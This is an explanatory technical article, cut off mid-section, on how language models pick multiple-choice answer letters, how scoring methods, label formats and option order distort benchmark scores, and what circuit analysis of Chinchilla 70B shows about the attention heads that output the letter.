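# How language models answer multiple-choice questions internally, and what their scores measure

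## What a multiple-choice score is made of

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. Researchers often test a model's knowledge with multiple-choice questions, each of which lists a few answers, only one of them right. The score is the share of questions on which the model picks the right answer. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a widely used exam of this kind, has roughly 16,000 questions in 57 subjects, from high-school biology to professional accounting. The format is popular in large part because a program can grade it by comparing a letter with an answer key, whereas a free-form answer needs a judge.

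Estimating a capability from the score is difficult because a model needs more than knowledge of the subject to produce the right letter, and sometimes it produces the right letter without that knowledge.

### From the question to the letter

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a typical MMLU prompt. The question is when, according to Marx, religion would disappear. Option A is a fall in church attendance below 15 percent, B is a growing belief in science and technology, C, the right answer, is a socialist revolution that makes capitalist ideology unnecessary, and D is a new moral individualism. The prompt ends with the word "Answer:" and an opening bracket, and the model has to supply what follows.

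To earn the point for the right reason, a model has to judge the four options against the question, pick the socialist revolution, find the letter next to it, and output that letter. An option's text is its option content, its label is its answer letter, and matching the two is letter binding. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses the older name "symbol binding". These steps describe the task, and it takes experiments to find out whether a particular model performs them in this order, or as separate operations at all.

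A model can manage the first two steps and fail at the others. If it settles on the revolution but then outputs B, the letter of a different option, it gets the same mark as a model whose training data never mentioned Marx. A model that favours A whatever the question loses points when the right option has another letter and gains undeserved ones when the right option is A. Spacing also matters, because models treat a letter with a space before it and the same letter without one as different symbols. Lieberum and colleagues chose the ending of their prompt to keep the model from spreading its probability over several near-identical versions of one letter.

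A model can also score points without knowing the answer. A blind guess among four options succeeds a quarter of the time. A model that can rule out only the church-attendance figure guesses among three and succeeds a third of the time. The wording of the options may give away the right one to a model that ignores the question. In *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, an instructional text for educators, Frary (1988) points out that examinees can recognise answers they cannot produce. Whether recognition counts as imitation depends on the capability being measured. It is the capability needed for a job that always supplies candidate answers, but it is weaker than the capability needed to write the answer unaided.

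### Three ways to score an answer

The evaluator also has to decide what counts as the model's answer. In letter scoring, the prompt lists the options with their letters, and the evaluator takes whichever of A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as the next token. The evaluator ignores all other tokens, so a model that would have continued with a line break can still be marked correct.

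Cloze scoring does away with the letters. The evaluator leaves the options out of the prompt, appends each one to the question in turn, and adds up the log-probabilities of its pieces:

score(option) = Σ log P(next piece of the option | question, earlier pieces)

The option with the highest score is the answer. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) notes that the order of the options cannot matter, because the model scores each one without the others in its input. Letter binding isn't needed either. But the raw sum falls as an option gets longer, because each additional piece multiplies the total probability by a number below one. In an invented example, an option of three pieces, each with probability 0.5, has a total probability of 0.125, while an option of eight pieces, each with probability 0.7, has about 0.058. The second option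 loses even though each of its pieces is more probable. Evaluators therefore usually divide the score by the option's length, in characters or in pieces, as *Models Know Models Best* (2026) describes.

An option can also score well because it is a common phrase, whatever the question. Robinson and Wingate describe this problem in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022). The usual remedy is to subtract the option's log-probability without the question from its log-probability with the question. The difference, called pointwise mutual information (PMI), measures how much the question raised the option's probability. This doubles the computation, so a four-option question takes eight runs of the model, while letter scoring takes one. Cloze scoring also doesn't work for some questions. An option such as "none of the above" makes no sense when the prompt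 doesn't list the other options. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluations, notes this limitation.

Cloze scoring is a different task from letter scoring because it removes both the need to find a letter and the chance to compare the options. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a hybrid that separates the two, in which the prompt lists the options without letters and the evaluator scores the full text of each.

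The third way is to let the model write a reply, which a program then searches for a pattern such as "answer is (C)". Evaluators more or less have to do this with models that reason at length before answering, since the answer no longer comes directly after the prompt. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, tried five such search rules on the replies of five reasoning models and found that the same reply could yield different answers, or none. In one reply, the model wrote out the text of its chosen option instead of the letter. A strict rule found no answer, and a rule that takes the last single capital letter returned a C that was a unit of measurement in the option's text.

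Evaluations also differ in how they score unreadable replies. Jo and colleagues counted them as wrong. According to *ABCD* (2026), the standard code for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, picks an answer at random instead, so an unreadable reply to a ten-option question earns a tenth of a point on average rather than zero.

### The parts of a model that handle the question

All three rules use only the model's output. To find out which step went wrong, researchers examine the computation that produces that output. Describing this computation requires a few terms.

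A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them, so every token position carries a running sum, called the residual stream, through the layers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying and changing model internals, describes the residual stream as a shared memory that the layers update one after another.

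Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward block), which transforms the vector at each position without access to the others. At a given position, an attention head computes a query vector from the residual stream there, and a key vector and a value vector from each position up to and including that one. The head then applies a linear transformation to the values and adds them to the residual stream at the query's position, giving more weight to values whose keys more closely match the query.

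In the Marx question, the model predicts the letter from the final token, the opening bracket, but the content of option C is several lines earlier. MLPs cannot move information between tokens, so attention heads must bring any information about the options to the final position.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final token by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so they depend only on the differences between logits. To output C, the model needs a higher logit for C than for A, B and D.

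### Four tools for looking inside

Activation patching tests whether an internal vector affects the model's answer. In the version Wiegreffe and colleagues use, the experimenter first runs the model on a question whose correct option is, say, C. The experimenter then reorders the options so that the correct one is A, runs the model again, and stores a vector from this second run. Finally, the experimenter repeats the first run with the stored vector in place of the original. If the output changes from C to A, the vector carries information that helps determine which letter the model chooses. The procedure requires the model to answer both versions correctly, so its results describe how the model produces correct answers.

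Patching usually measures a total effect, which includes everything that later layers do with the altered vector. This makes a null result harder to interpret. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) warn that later components sometimes compensate for the intervention, which can make an important component appear to have no effect.

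Direct logit attribution works because the final residual stream vector is the sum of what all heads and MLPs have added. Each logit is therefore also a sum of their contributions, provided the model's final rescaling step is held fixed. Multiplying one head's output by the unembedding vector for C gives that head's contribution to the logit of C. Lieberum and colleagues then subtract the head's average contribution to the four letters, so a head that raises all four equally scores zero. The result shows whether the head favours the right letter over the others. The method misses components that work indirectly, by feeding information to other heads.

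In vocabulary projection, also known as the logit lens, the experimenter applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at a middle layer, as if the model had stopped there, and sees which tokens score highest. Plotting the scores layer by layer shows where C's score rises clearly above those of A, B and D. The method cannot establish what caused the answer, because the experimenter does not intervene on the model. An early layer in which no letter leads may still contain the answer in a form that the unembedding matrix does not pick up, so Wiegreffe and colleagues call negative results in early layers uninformative.

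A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors. They collect the vectors for many questions, attach a label to each, and fit a linear rule that predicts the label from the vector. A knowledge probe predicts the correct option, and a prediction probe predicts the option the model is about to output. High accuracy shows that the information is linearly accessible in the vectors, as *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) puts it. Only an intervention can show whether the model uses that information.

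### How much a binding failure can cost

Simple arithmetic gives a feel for the stakes without any of these tools. The following model is an illustration and fits no particular system. Suppose a language model knows a share K of the answers, binds letters correctly with probability b, and in all other cases guesses evenly among k options. On a share Kb of the questions it both knows the answer and finds the letter. On the rest it is right one time in k:

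accuracy = Kb + (1 − Kb)/k

With K = 0.6, b = 0.5 and k = 4, the first term is 0.3 and the second is 0.7/4 = 0.175, so accuracy is 47.5%. With perfect binding, accuracy would be 0.6 + 0.4/4, or 70%. Knowledge is the same in both cases, so the 22.5-point difference is due to binding. With b = 1 and five options, this is the formula Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026) used in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification* to simulate examinees in medical and dental exams.

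Educators have long had a way to take the guesses out:

corrected score = (accuracy − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k)

Chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. Frary gives the traditional version, the number of right answers minus W/(k − 1), where W is the number of wrong answers, because guessing should produce about one right answer for every k − 1 wrong ones. An examinee with 25 right and 12 wrong on a five-option test scores 22. If the examinee answers every question, dividing by the number of questions gives the first version. AI benchmarks also use the correction. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, applies it question by question because the number of options varies, and scores below chance come out negative. Qian and colleagues set such scores to zero.

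In the example, the correction turns 70% into 0.6, which is K, and 47.5% into 0.3, which is Kb. It can't recover K from the second score, because a model that knows 30% of the answers and binds perfectly has the same accuracy as one that knows 60% and binds half the time. The correction also doesn't change which of two models scores higher on a test, provided that all questions have the same number of options and the models answer every one.

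Both formulas assume that a model either knows the answer or knows nothing about it. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* (Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow, 2023), a review of 21 scoring rules, lists this among the standard criticisms, along with the assumption that every error is a failed guess. A model that knows no answers but can always rule out two of the four options will score 50%, and the correction credits it with knowing a third of the answers. Misinformation lowers the score instead. A model that firmly believes a wrong option does worse than one that guesses, but the formulas treat its errors as unlucky guesses. The correction also removes only the average gain from guessing, so a model that guesses unusually well by luck still scores too high. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tests schemes from education that address some of these problems, for instance by letting a model abstain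 or cross out options it considers wrong, but they require different prompts and cannot correct an existing score.

The formula's treatment of b is just as crude, because it assumes that a model guesses evenly when it fails to bind. If the model instead attaches a wrong letter every time, it gets none of those questions right, and accuracy in the example drops to 0.3 + 0.4/4 = 40%. The corrected score is then 0.2, a third of what the model knows. If the model tends to choose A when binding fails, the result depends on how often A is the right answer. Estimating K from a letter score therefore requires measuring binding separately, on questions easy enough that ignorance cannot explain the errors.

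## Testing whether a model matches letters to options reliably

Wiegreffe and colleagues built a question set called Copying Colors from Context, or Colors, to measure letter binding on its own. A typical item contains the statement that corn is yellow, a question about what color corn is, and the options yellow, grey, blue and pink, labeled A to D. The prompt already contains the answer, so the model only has to find yellow in the list and output its letter.

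### A test with the answer in the prompt

Colors has 105 test items, and each prompt opens with three solved examples. The researchers first removed the options and had the models write the color itself. All ten models, from the Olmo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, scored 100%. If a model then fails on the lettered version, it fails because of the format.

For the lettered version, the researchers put the right color in each of the four positions and used three sets of labels (A/B/C/D, Q/Z/R/X and 1/2/3/4), so each item appears in twelve forms. They averaged a model's accuracy over the four positions for each label set and reported the lowest of the three averages.

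Averaging over positions also repairs a weakness in the formula accuracy = Kb + (1 − Kb)/k, which assumes that a model guesses evenly when it fails to bind. Suppose that it outputs letter j with probability π_j in those cases. When the right option has letter j, accuracy is

Kb + (1 − Kb)π_j

The values of π_j add up to one, so their average over the k letters is 1/k. If the model binds equally well at every position, its average accuracy is therefore still Kb + (1 − Kb)/k, whichever letters it favours. On Colors, K is 1, so applying the correction for guessing to the average accuracy gives b.

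Most of the ten models could match labels to options with all three label sets. Many scored at or near 100% on Colors but far lower on MMLU and HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text. Olmo 7B Instruct, for instance, scored 100% on Colors with the letters A to D, 62.4% on HellaSwag and 53.5% on MMLU. A basic inability to use the multiple-choice format therefore cannot explain its errors on MMLU.

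The first version of the study, which used older models and only two options per item, shows failure more clearly. In it, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the base version of the original Olmo 7B (before any training to follow instructions) was right 97% of the time when the answer was A and 52% when it was B. The average of about 75% gives b = 0.5. The two figures fit a model that binds half the time and otherwise almost always outputs A. An early checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) of the next release, Olmo 1.7 7B, was right 1% of the time when the answer was A and every time when it was B, so it had evidently learned to output B.

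Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) expanded Colors for *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, and tested models on it without solved examples. They scored the token each model output, so any reply other than the right label counted as wrong. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, got 6%. When they considered only the four listed letters, it got 30%, which on 50 items is indistinguishable from guessing. Three newer models did well with A/B/C/D, but two of them did much worse with random letters such as E/Z/F/L. The table also gives results for the easy part of ARC, a set of grade-school science questions.

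| Model | Colors, A/B/C/D | Colors, random letters | ARC Easy, A/B/C/D | ARC Easy, random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 90% | 93% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 70% | 79% | 57% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 100% | 52% | 73% | 26% |

Colors has only 50 items, so its figures are uncertain by several points, but the drops for Gemma and Qwen are much larger. On ARC Easy, which has 1,188 items, Qwen lost 47 points although the questions and options were the same. Anyone who saw only the 26% would conclude that the model knew almost no science. Digits lowered scores much less. With 1/2/3/4, Qwen still scored 100% on Colors and 66% on ARC Easy. A model that scores perfectly with one set of labels may do badly with another, so the evaluator should run Colors with the same labels and punctuation as the benchmark.

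Colors also depends on prior knowledge more than it appears to. When Mueller and colleagues changed the stated color, so that a prompt might call salmon meat yellow, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 92% to 72%. Replacing the object but keeping the color lowered it to 70%. Changing both, as in a prompt about a yellow banana, gave 96%. The errors therefore seem to come from a clash between the prompt and what the model has learned about the object. Some of the wrong replies may have been something other than a letter, and those wouldn't be binding errors. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026), which treats choosing an option and binding its letter as separate stages, avoids the clash by writing "this object" in place of the object's name. That wording seems better for anyone running the test today.

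### Does binding come with size?

Before Colors existed, Lieberum and colleagues compared three sizes of Chinchilla, a family of DeepMind language models, on MMLU. They scored each model once by the answer's letter and once by its text. The model with 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored 25% by letter and 27% by text. The 7-billion model scored 26% and 32%, and the 70-billion model scored 68% and 65%.

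Guessing yields 25%, so the letter scores alone don't distinguish the two smaller models. With text scoring, the 7-billion-parameter model scores seven percentage points above chance. The researchers concluded that this model has some of the relevant knowledge but can't turn it into a letter choice.

The evidence for this is modest. On a test as long as MMLU, sampling error is below half a point, so the gap is real. But correcting for guessing turns 32% into about 9%, so by this measure failed binding could be hiding knowledge of at most about 9% of the answers. Even that may be too high, since the wording of some right answers makes them easier to pick out. From 7 to 70 billion parameters, the letter score rises by 42 points and the text score by 33. Most of the improvement therefore appears without any letters, so the comparison doesn't support the idea that the larger model's advantage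 is mostly a matter of format.

A second experiment strengthens the evidence for the binding failure. The researchers gave the models a word fragment, such as "concent", and asked which of four lettered options matched it. The options were that fragment and three others, so the task required no factual knowledge. Only the 70-billion-parameter model beat chance. The smaller models' average loss (the negative log-probability of the right letter) was ln 4, or about 1.39, the same as if they had spread their probability evenly over A, B, C and D. They used the prompt to narrow the reply to those four letters but could not identify the right one.

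Binding does not require tens of billions of parameters. Qwen 2.5 0.5B scored 100% on Colors with less than a tenth of the parameters of the 7-billion Chinchilla. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the skill appeared late because multiple-choice questions are rare in training data, rather than because the task is hard for a neural network. Wiegreffe and colleagues' tests of Olmo 7B checkpoints support this explanation. With model size unchanged, accuracy on Colors rose from near chance to nearly 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, out of about 652,000. Some checkpoints that could bind still did poorly on the harder benchmarks. At 100,000 and 200,000 steps, the right letter led the others by only a small margin, which kept growing long after accuracy had levelled off.

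Someone comparing checkpoints can misread a jump in the MMLU letter score as a jump in knowledge. The model may have learned the format at that point, while its knowledge of law or biology grew steadily before and after. Running Colors on the same checkpoints would show whether this happened.

### Changing the order of the options

A model that passes Colors can still choose by letter on harder questions. In the two-option experiments, the final version of Olmo 1.7 7B scored 99% on Colors, but on HellaSwag it chose A in both orders of the options for 94% of the questions.

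Robinson and Wingate tested whether models match letters to options by changing the order of the options in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*. In one example, the options were pizza, lollipop and French beans, and GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, chose A, pizza. When they put the beans first and the pizza last, it chose A again, which was now French beans. People mostly give the same answer in any order, and Robinson and Wingate called a model's ability to do the same multiple choice symbol binding.

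Robinson and Wingate measured this by asking each question in every possible order, 24 of them for four options, and recording which option content the model chose each time. The proportion of plurality agreement (PPA) is the share of orders in which the model made its most frequent choice. On 100 science questions, Codex and the larger InstructGPT, both of which OpenAI had made by training GPT-3 further, were far more consistent than GPT-3. GPT-2 and the smaller InstructGPT stayed close to the baseline of 25%. Solved examples in the prompt helped every model. Consistency helped when models answered by letter. On the full set of questions, Codex got 83.0% by letter and at best 65.6% by cloze scoring, while GPT-3 got 41.4% by letter and 57.4% by cloze. Robinson and Wingate thought that practice with code might help, because programs constantly use symbols to refer to items in lists. But CodeParrot,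 a version of GPT-2 trained on code, did no better than GPT-2.

PPA has two weaknesses as a measure of binding. First, its 25% baseline is exact for a model that always outputs the same letter, but a model that picks at random has an expected PPA of about 35%, because over 24 orders it will favour some option by luck. Second, ignorance lowers PPA. A model may bind perfectly but have no view on a science question, in which case a slight bias towards B will decide its answer in every order. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka studied order effects as a problem in their own right in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to the Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2024), and it makes sense to treat them separately from binding. Colors is the better test of whether a model can bind, while reordering the benchmark's own options shows how much the letters influence the score in practice.

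The simplest check is to shuffle the options once and compare the two scores, and it is nearly useless. If the right answers are spread evenly over the letters before and after the shuffle, a model that always outputs A gets 25% both times. The evaluator has to compare the answers question by question. Permutation accuracy does this by counting a question as right only if the model picks the right option in every order tested. The two-option results of Wiegreffe and colleagues give both figures for models from 2023 and 2024:

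| Benchmark and model | Average accuracy | Right in both orders | Same letter in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, Olmo 1.7 7B | 53% | 6% | 94% |
| HellaSwag, Llama 2 7B Chat | 72% | 51% | 42% |
| HellaSwag, Llama 2 13B Chat | 81% | 70% | 21% |
| MMLU, Llama 2 7B Chat | 68% | 50% | 36% |
| MMLU, Llama 2 13B Chat | 72% | 58% | 28% |

A model that outputs the same letter twice is right exactly once, so average accuracy equals permutation accuracy plus half of the last column. For Llama 2 13B Chat on MMLU, that is 58 + 14 = 72%. The letter or its position determined the model's answer on more than a quarter of these questions. All three models scored at least 95% on Colors, so the table mostly shows them falling back on a preferred letter when they were unsure of the answer.

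Permutation accuracy is a strict measure, and adding more orders makes it stricter. Someone who guesses independently among four options each time will get all four rotations of a question right about 0.4% of the time. Permutation accuracy is best read alongside average accuracy, as a lower bound on what the model can reliably pick out, and it shouldn't replace K in the formula.

### Estimating the letter preference

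Testing every order of the options takes many runs, since four options have 24 orders and five have 120. Rotation needs only as many runs as there are options. In each new run, the last option moves to the front and the others shift down by one, so that every option appears at every letter once. Robinson and Wingate report that the developers of a model called Atlas used rotation on MMLU in 2022 and added up each option's probabilities across the runs.

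Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, went a step further with a method called PriDe, which estimates the letter preference itself. They assume that the probability of a letter is proportional to a product:

P(letter i | order) ∝ prior(i) × content(option at i)

The prior is the model's preference for the letter whatever stands there, and the content term is its preference for the option whatever its letter. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Over a full rotation each option visits each letter once, so the content terms add up to the same total for every letter and cancel when the probabilities are normalised. What remains is the prior:

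prior(i) = softmax[(1/k) Σ log P(i | order)], summed over the k rotations

The content term is each observed probability divided by the prior, with the results rescaled to sum to one. The method saves computation by estimating the prior on a small sample of questions and applying the average to all the others, which need only one run each.

Take an invented question with three options: which planet has the shortest year? A model gives these probabilities in the three rotations:

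| Order of options | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury, Venus, Mars | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Mars, Mercury, Venus | 50% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| Venus, Mars, Mercury | 50% | 16.7% | 33.3% |

The model picks A every time and is right one time in three, so its permutation accuracy is zero. Averaging the logarithms in each column amounts to taking a geometric mean, which is 0.572 for A and 0.191 for both B and C. Rescaled to sum to one, the prior is 60%, 20% and 20%. In the second row, dividing by the prior gives 0.83 for Mars, 1.67 for Mercury and 0.83 for Venus, or 25%, 50% and 25% after rescaling. The other two rows lead to the same percentages, so the corrected answer is Mercury in every row, which is right, and the model's original errors came from its strong bias toward A.

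Real data will not fit the product as neatly, and the results of Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest some caution about reusing a prior. The original Olmo 7B base model chose A in both orders for 69% of HellaSwag questions, but on MMLU it chose B in both orders for 76%. Using the prior from one benchmark to correct the other would have made the results worse. The early Olmo 1.7 checkpoint that always output B on Colors leaned toward the first option when the labels were C and D. The evaluator should therefore estimate the prior on a sample of the benchmark being corrected, using the same prompt. Rotation also keeps A in first place, so the prior combines a preference for the letter with a preference for the position. This doesn't matter for correcting a score, but explaining the preference would take runs with other labels.

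PriDe cannot fix a model's failure to match letters to options. On the word-fragment task, the smaller Chinchilla models spread their probability evenly over the four letters, so they had no letter preference worth removing, but they still could not identify the right letter. Dividing their probabilities by an even prior would leave them even.

### How large the effects are in newer models

Models have become much better at matching letters to options when the labels are ordinary and the content is easy. In 2022, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters was barely more consistent than always choosing the same letter. Mueller and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a third of that size, scored 100% on Colors both before and after they moved the right answer. On ARC, moving the answer changed the accuracy of the three newer models by two points at most. This rules out a large loss of accuracy, but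 totals don't show how many individual answers changed.

More recent models are still sensitive to labels and punctuation. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, tested models that answer questions about images. They combined four label sets, four ways of punctuating a label and three ways of separating the options into 48 prompt formats, and rotated the options so that their order would not affect the comparison. In the worst case, on one of five benchmarks, changing the format raised the open model LLaVA-OV's score by nearly 50 points and its rank from second-lowest to first among seven models.

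Larger and newer models generally varied less than that, but their scores still changed with the format. On V*Bench, a test with high-resolution images, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mini ranged from 67.6% to 71.8% over the 48 formats, and GPT-5.2 nano from 57.2% to 61.4%. Mini scored higher than nano under every format, but the format did affect which Qwen2.5-VL model scored higher, with the 7-billion-parameter version beating the 32-billion one under seven formats. Larger models weren't always more stable, since Gemma 3 varied more at 27 billion parameters than at 4 billion.

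Rosenthal and colleagues trace part of the variation to how models split text into tokens. In some formats, the opening bracket and the letter merge into one token, so the separate letter token that the model should output never appears in the prompt. Models whose tokenizers do this often lost accuracy in those formats. Gemma 3 always keeps the letter separate, and its accuracy varied least of the seven models. An evaluator can check for merged labels in a minute, before running the evaluation.

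The crude failures have shrunk, but the dependence on format remains. It is harder to say how strongly order still affects the best current models, because Rosenthal and colleagues removed order from their comparison, and Mueller and colleagues tested nothing larger than 8 billion parameters. Neither study measures order effects in models that reason at length before answering. By the time such a model outputs its letter, its reasoning has usually named the answer, so the letter's probability is close to one regardless of the model's initial preference. PriDe relies on these probabilities, so it can reveal little about that preference. For these models, the evaluator can still rotate the options and compare the final answers, but should also repeat each question several times in one fixed order. Reasoning models usually sample their replies at random, so some answers will change between runs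 even when the order doesn't, and only disagreement beyond that level is an effect of order.

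## How Chinchilla finds the answer letter

Tests such as Colors measure how often a model matches options to letters, but not how it does so. Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to find out how the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla does it. Of the three sizes, only this one could match word fragments to their letters. They used circuit analysis, which involves looking for the components of a model that produce a particular behaviour. They started at the output, looked for the components that write the letter, and then worked backwards to find where those components get their input.

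Chinchilla 70B has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 5,120 heads. The researchers used questions from six MMLU topics on which the model does particularly well, assuming that a circuit would be easier to find there. The prompts contained no solved examples. Each had the form of the Marx example, with an opening line about a highly knowledgeable AI that answers multiple-choice questions on the topic. The researchers studied only how the model gets from the right option to its letter, not how it works out which option is right.

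### Finding the components that write the letter

The first step was direct logit attribution. The final rescaling step, which the method holds fixed, is in Chinchilla a division by the residual stream vector's root mean square (RMS), a measure of its size. For a component that writes the vector f at the final token, with u(x) as the unembedding vector of letter x, the contribution to that letter's logit and the net effect are:

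Δ(x) = u(x) · f / RMS

net effect = Δ(right letter) − [Δ(A) + Δ(B) + Δ(C) + Δ(D)]/4

Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of C, 1 to D, and 0.5 each to A and B. The average is 1, so the head's net effect is +1 if C is right and −0.5 if A is right.

The researchers could instead have subtracted the average over the whole vocabulary. That would also have credited components that raise all four letters above every other token, and they found several of these early in the project. Because the circuit they describe leaves out these components, it explains how the model chooses among the four letters, but not why it answers with one of them.

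Averaged over 128 prompts, a few components had moderately large net effects and many had small ones. The top 45 (32 heads and 13 MLPs), under 1% of the model's components, supplied 80% of the total positive effect. That total excludes components that consistently reduce support for the right letter, so the 80% doesn't account for their negative effects.

### Patching the 45 components

A component's large contribution to a logit may have little influence on the answer if later components cancel it. To check for this, the researchers used activation patching, with pairs of unrelated prompts instead of two orderings of one question. They ran the model on the first prompt, replaced the outputs of chosen components with those from the second, and scored the result against the second prompt's right answer.

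Patching all 45 together recovered most of the accuracy and loss that the model achieves when it runs on the other prompt. Lieberum and colleagues tested this on 128 prompts for each of the four letters.

Some of this success follows from choosing the components with the largest contributions, since replacing the largest terms in a sum usually changes the sum. But the result also shows that the other 5,155 components don't undo the change. The inserted outputs came from a question on a different subject, with different options, and they still led the model to the right letter. By this stage, the signal must therefore represent something close to a letter or a position in the list, with little of the answer's content.

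### What the heads attend to

The researchers next examined where the 32 heads get their information. Attention weights alone can mislead, because a head that attends strongly to a position takes almost nothing from it if the value vector there is close to zero. They therefore multiplied each weight by the length of the value vector. Measured this way from the final token, the heads fell into four groups without sharp boundaries.

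Correct letter heads attend to the label of the right option. Single letter heads attend mostly to one fixed label, such as B. Uniform heads spread their attention about evenly over the four labels. Amplification heads come late in the network and attend to the last few tokens of the prompt. The researchers think these heads strengthen a letter signal that is already present.

Most single letter heads behave the same way whichever answer is right, so they can't find it on their own. The vector at a single label also usually contains too little information to identify the answer, because the model processes text from left to right. For example, the vector at label B contains nothing about the text of options B, C and D. By label D, the model has already processed the other three options, so it could in principle choose D by elimination. Together, several single letter heads might still form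 a working rule for finding the answer.

The 13 MLPs are similarly specialised. Most contribute strongly to one or two letters when those are correct, and contribute little or even negatively to the others. Chinchilla's ability to name letters therefore comes partly from components specialised for particular letters, alongside the correct letter heads, which apply one rule to all four.

The left-to-right order also limits how a correct letter head can work. These heads attend to the labels, and each label comes before the text of its option. In the Marx question, the vector at label C therefore contains nothing about a socialist revolution, so the head can't use it to identify the right content. The information about which label to attend to most likely comes from the final token, where the head forms its query. Lieberum and colleagues had thought the model might instead copy each letter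 forward onto the text of its option, attend to the text of the right option, and pick up the letter there.

A head could get around this by using the options that come before each label. It could ignore any label that comes after the right answer and, among the remaining labels, prefer the one with the most wrong options before it. If C is right, this rule excludes D and ranks C above B and A. The researchers think that one head, L30 H45 (head 45 in layer 30), may use some variant of the rule. They found no sign of it in the correct letter heads, and their analysis of the queries and keys showed why.

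### Where the query comes from

To find out what shapes the query, the researchers used path patching, which changes only what one component passes to another, then runs the rest of the model as usual. For each earlier component, they replaced its contribution to a correct letter head's query input with its contribution on another prompt, then measured whether the head's attention shifted to that prompt's correct letter.

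L24 H18 had the largest and most consistent effect. When the researchers earlier patched the 45 components one at a time, its total effect was very large but its direct effect on the letters was small. Path patching showed that L24 H18 affects the answer mainly by influencing the correct letter heads, which explains the difference. From the final token, it attends to the last tokens of the correct option's text. L19 H51 and L26 H20 do the same, and the researchers named these heads content gatherers. Sometimes they divide their attention between the endings of several options, which may reflect uncertainty about the answer.

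Three other heads, L26 H32, L32 H26 and L35 H56, also strongly affect the query but attend mostly to the last two tokens of the prompt. The researchers speculate that these heads clean up or amplify what the content gatherers have written there.

On this account, the vectors at the end of option C in the Marx question contain a summary of the option's text. L24 H18 attends to them from the final token, the opening bracket, and writes information about them into the residual stream at that position. L40 H62, a correct letter head with the largest direct effect of any head, forms a query from the residual stream that matches the key at label C. It copies the letter from that label and raises C's logit, and amplification heads probably raise it further. The patching experiments support the link from L24 H18 to the correct letter heads, but the summary of the option's text and the amplification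 step remain hypotheses.

A head that attends to label C can raise the logit of C only if the vector there identifies the letter in a form the head can use. The researchers calculated how much each correct letter head would favour a letter if it attended to that letter's label alone, using the residual stream at successive depths. The effect grew steadily through the network, almost entirely because of MLPs, mostly after layer 15. These MLPs do the same thing whichever option is right, and different correct letter heads depend on different ones. The researchers called them symbol binding MLPs. The name is a little misleading, because the label comes before the option's text, so the MLPs acting there cannot be attaching the letter to that text.

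### Three dimensions that separate the labels

How strongly a head attends to a label depends on the dot product of its query q with the label's key k. Lieberum and colleagues collected queries at the final token and keys at the labels for 1,024 prompts. They split each vector into its average over the dataset, written q̄ or k̄, and a remainder, δq or δk:

q · k = q̄ · k̄ + δq · k̄ + q̄ · δk + δq · δk

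The average key is the same for all labels, so the first two terms cannot favour one label over another. The third term could if the key at a label showed whether that label was right, as the elimination rule would require. In the measurements, only the last term identified the right letter. The keys alone therefore don't identify it, and a correct letter head needs a query that changes with the answer.

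The researchers then applied singular value decomposition to the remainders to find the directions in which these vectors vary most. Three directions captured roughly 65–80% of the variation in queries and keys. When they discarded everything else, the heads did just as well on ordinary prompts. In this three-dimensional space, the keys for A, B, C and D form tight clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron. The queries point towards the corner of the right letter but are more scattered, which the researchers suspect reflects the model's uncertainty.

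Four points whose average is zero span at most three dimensions, so three are enough for any code that only tells four labels apart. The compression to three dimensions is therefore not very surprising, but it shows that the heads need little information beyond which label is which. It doesn't establish what distinguishes the labels, which could be the letter itself or its place in the list.

In an ordinary prompt, an option's letter matches its position, because B is always second. The researchers guessed that the space encodes "Nth item in a list". This would let the content gatherers pass on something like "third option" without referring to the letter C. Mueller and colleagues later found evidence for such an index in smaller models.

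### New labels break the pattern

To test the guess, the researchers changed the prompt but kept the three directions they had derived from A, B, C and D. They used the three-dimensional queries and keys to compute the attention of the correct letter heads, then inserted that attention into a run on another prompt. They compared the resulting loss with the loss from using the full vectors.

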